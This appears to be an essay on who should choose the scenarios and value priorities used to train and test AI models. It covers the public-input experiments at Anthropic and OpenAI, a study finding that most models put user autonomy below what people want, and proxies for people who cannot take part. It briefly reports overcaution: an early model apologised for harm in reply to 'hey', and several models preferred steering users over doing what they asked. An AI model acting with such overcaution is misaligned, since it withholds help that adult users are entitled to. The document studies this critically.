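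The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less useful, but the public chose only the principles, not the scenarios. Anthropic used the same database of requests for both constitutions and later called this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to those requests. For example, a principle about disabled people makes no difference when the grading model applies it to a request for a pasta recipe. Anthropic also decided how to weight the training data. An early version of the model answered "hey" by apologising for its harmful previous responses, because too much of the training data was about avoiding harm. The developers reduced the weight of that data without a vote by the participants.

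The organisers made several other decisions that shaped the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They limited the public's list to 95 ideas because Anthropic's had 95. They also screened out people who hadn't recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because participants in the pilot had been confused. Huang and colleagues cite a survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screening probably excluded a large part of the public. AI can still affect the people excluded, for example when a chatbot reads their job applications. To its credit, Anthropic published these decisions, so outsiders can criticise them.

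OpenAI ran a more international exercise two years later, which it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

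That figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI tried to pick requests where the ideal response was open to dispute, and acknowledges that its selection "shaped the feedback". A selection with more political requests would probably have produced less agreement. The ranking model had also learned from human preferences, so it may have been partly predicting what people like instead of applying the document. OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposed changes and deferred or rejected others, without checking the final wording with the participants. It is fair to call this consultation. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the project's unresolved concerns.

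### The Coverage Trilemma

In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (September 2026), Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues examine whether the available models match what people want. They used five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) and wrote one dilemma for each of the ten possible pairs. In the dilemma that sets helpfulness against autonomy, somebody with few savings wants to resign after a bad day at work. The chatbot can either talk through the decision first or simply write the resignation letter.

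The researchers recruited 1,789 American adults and kept usable answers from 1,649. Each person saw every dilemma twice with the options reversed, and an answer counted only if it was the same both times. A person's profile is the share of these consistent choices that went to each value. They also put the same dilemmas to 27 language models in 21 wordings each, and kept the 23 models whose answers were consistent enough.

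| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 |

About 37% of the participants therefore had a first priority that no model shared. At five of the six companies, the newest model also gave autonomy less weight than the oldest did. The drop was mainly in the low-stakes dilemmas, where concern for safety doesn't explain it well. The companies have released newer models since, so the pattern may have changed. If it hasn't, it weakens the argument that dissatisfied users can switch to another company, because all six may offer models with much the same priorities.

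Mitic and colleagues measure the mismatch as regret. If $\pi_k$ is the share of a person's choices that went to value $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the same share for a model, the person's regret with the best model on the menu is

$$\max_k \pi_k - \max_{\alpha} \sum_k \pi_k \alpha_k$$

The benchmark is an imaginary model that puts all its weight on the person's favourite value. Mean regret was 0.140 overall, 0.201 for people who put autonomy first and 0.106 for those who put safety first.

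Part of the 0.140 comes from the measure, not the models, because even perfect agreement counts as a substantial mismatch. Each value appears in only four of the ten dilemmas, so somebody who answers consistently and always chooses autonomy when it is available gives it a share of only 40%. Suppose this person's other choices are 30% honesty, 20% safety, 10% helpfulness and no equity. A model that made the same choice in all ten dilemmas would score 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which leaves a regret of 0.10.

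The same problem affects the proposed remedy. The researchers calculate that two imaginary models, one purely honest and one purely in favour of autonomy, would have 47% less mean regret than all 23 real ones. But a real model that always chose autonomy would also have a share of about 40% in this test, not 100%. When the researchers measured the distance between each person's profile and the nearest model's, the two pure models did 3.6 times worse than the existing 23. They present the pure models as a diagnosis, not as products to release. The evidence for a gap in autonomy is more robust, because both measures and the plain counts show it. In a dilemma about a satirical sketch that uses male stereotypes, 74% of people chose to write it as requested, compared with 30% of the models' answers.

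The trilemma in the title is that a developer generally can't give all users the best available match, keep regret equal between groups, and offer only a few models. The best menus of three imaginary models show the conflict:

| Menu | Mean regret | Regret of the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 23 existing models | 0.140 | 0.201 (autonomy) |
| Best three for the average | 0.032 | 0.215 (equity) |
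| Best three for the worst served | 0.045 | 0.093 |

A survey of preferences can't settle the choice between the last two rows. As in training, somebody has to decide between the average and the worst-off group, and the participants weren't asked about that.

### Who chooses the first scenarios

Mitic and colleagues also wrote the dilemmas, which they list as a limitation of the study. With only one dilemma for each pair of values, a value's popularity depends heavily on the story that represents it. In the resignation dilemma, 64% of people wanted the chatbot to talk the decision through. If the user had been a retired man resigning from a golf club committee, most of them would probably have wanted it to just write the letter, and autonomy would have been the more popular value. Equity might also have been more popular with different dilemmas. Its dilemmas include steering a business owner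 towards a contractor who charges 15% more and toning down the satirical sketch. None involves a chatbot that gives minority-language patients worse medical advice, which is an equally good example of inequity.

The study weights the ten pairs equally, which is also a choice of scenario distribution. A request to optimise a drone for heavy loads counts as much as a request for feedback on a novel, which people surely make more often. The result is therefore a finding about these ten stories as well as about Americans.

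Consulting the public about which scenarios matter leads to a regress, because whoever runs the consultation first has to choose some scenarios to present. If a citizens' panel chooses them, somebody has to brief the panel, and the briefing will contain examples, which someone also has to choose. Steingrüber and Baum describe a related problem, which they call bootstrapping. A democratic vote is supposed to justify a decision, but its rules already include moral assumptions, such as that all votes should count equally, and a vote held under those rules can't justify those assumptions.

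One reply is to let people contribute their own proposals. Participants in Anthropic's experiment could write their own statements, and Huang and colleagues think the 21 starting statements made little difference among the 275 that remained. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to testing by inviting outside experts and affected communities to propose behaviours to test for. A program turns accepted proposals into simulated conversations, and the benchmark had 809 measures in October 2026. Submitting a proposal takes no programming skills, but it does require a justification, such as published research, which a group that researchers have ignored will find hard to supply. Accepting outside proposals makes the first choice of scenarios less decisive, but moderators still screen them, and the people with time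 to contribute are seldom a fair sample.

The organisers can also publish their reasons. Mitic and colleagues printed all ten dilemmas, so readers can see what is missing from them. Publication takes little effort and meets part of Lazar's publicity requirement. But reasons are of limited use to people who can't act on them, so the organisers also have to offer a right of appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that without justifications, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration, decisions by algorithm become "governance by no one". An appeal against a scenario distribution could be quite simple. For example, a patients' group could submit fifty questions that the chatbot gets wrong, and the health service would have to add them to its tests or explain within a month why not. Someone other than the person who chose the original tests should review any refusal.

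Later revision is probably the best reply, because the first agenda then doesn't have to be right. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as evolving through public feedback and experience of how people use the models. Revision works poorly if the feedback comes only from people who kept using the model, because it then leaves out people such as patients who gave up on the chatbot after three wrong answers. Revision also comes too late for anyone the first version seriously harmed, and a company that alone decides when to revise can ignore feedback whenever it likes.

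The regress has no neutral starting point, but neither does any parliament, since somebody drew the first constituencies. The first choice does less damage if people can change it later without permission from whoever made it. None of the experiments at Anthropic or OpenAI gave the public that power. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) cautions that agreeing on a fair procedure addresses disagreement about whose values count but leaves other causes of failure in place. A panel can vote fairly to give a minority language a 20% weight and still get a bad chatbot if nobody can find enough good text in that language.

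### People and animals who cannot take part

All these proposals assume that the people with a stake can speak. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that shared principles for AI are legitimate only if people's right to speak about and influence them is recognised first. Some of those with the most at stake can't use such a right, so the legitimacy of choices that affect them must depend on more than authorisation.

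Children are the easiest case, because they can take part to some extent. A tester might learn something from a ten-year-old's account of what she does when a school bus stops. But the studies by Anthropic and by Mitic and colleagues recruited only adults. ImpactBench covers teenagers by having a language model play them, which is an easy way to find obvious failures but can't provide information about teenagers that the model lacks. Parents can speak for their children on most matters, but they are less reliable where their interests differ from their children's, for instance over whether a chatbot should tell a parent what a fifteen-year-old asked about contraception. An independent children's advocate would be a better choice for such scenarios.

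Future people can't correct their representatives at all. They have a stake in any risk of permanent harm and in the choice of languages, since a language that no system supports today may have fewer speakers in fifty years. Mitic and colleagues acknowledge that their five values leave out effects on later generations. Some governments have appointed officials, such as the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, to speak for them. Such an official has to guess what future people will want, but can fairly safely assume that they will want to be alive and able to reverse their predecessors' mistakes. That is a reason to give irreversible harms more weight than today's voters might.

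Animals can't speak for themselves either, and people disagree more deeply about how much their interests count. A developer of self-driving cars will probably test for deer, because hitting one can kill the people in the car, but has much less reason to test for hedgehogs. A representative for animals could at least ask the developer to test for hedgehogs and to explain a refusal. The representative would have no special authority on the moral question of how much weight to give the result.

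Every proxy raises the problem of who chooses it and judges how well it does its job. A company shouldn't choose the proxy for people its product puts at risk. Proxies should publish what they asked for and what happened, because the people they represent can't check.

### Different choosers for different choices

No single candidate is suitable for every decision. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining experts and the public, either by giving them different scenarios or by dividing up the steps of a decision. The public might identify the considerations that matter, for example, and experts might add any that it missed. Applied to scenario distributions, this could look as follows:

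| Choice | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms every developer must test for | The legislature, with a regulator to fill in the detail | It binds everyone, including people who aren't customers |
| How much each language counts in a public health service's tests | The service's board, after hearing from patients in both groups | The patients bear the errors, and the public can hold the board to account |
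| Which questions test a dialect well | People who speak it | They know what others would miss |
| How to reach the chosen aim with a limited amount of data | Engineers | The answer depends mostly on facts about learning |
| Whether a chatbot argues before writing a resignation letter | The adult user | The result mainly affects that person |

A developer who discovers a dangerous gap in the tests should add the missing scenario at once and ask for approval afterwards. Adding a test is easy to undo, so it needs less authority than removing one. The data mixture for a large model is very hard to change after training, so the consultation has to come first.

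Dividing the work this way creates a new opportunity for abuse, because somebody has to decide which row a choice belongs in. Choosing the sampling exponent for the Gamayun model, which looked like an engineering setting, meant choosing Russian and English over smaller languages. Google DeepMind made the opposite mistake when it left the definition of severe harm to "society", which has no body that could answer on its behalf. A developer should therefore have to name who made each choice, and outsiders should be able to argue that a supposedly technical setting needs a public decision. The engineer who thought 10% was too low could have started that argument herself by taking her figures to the board.
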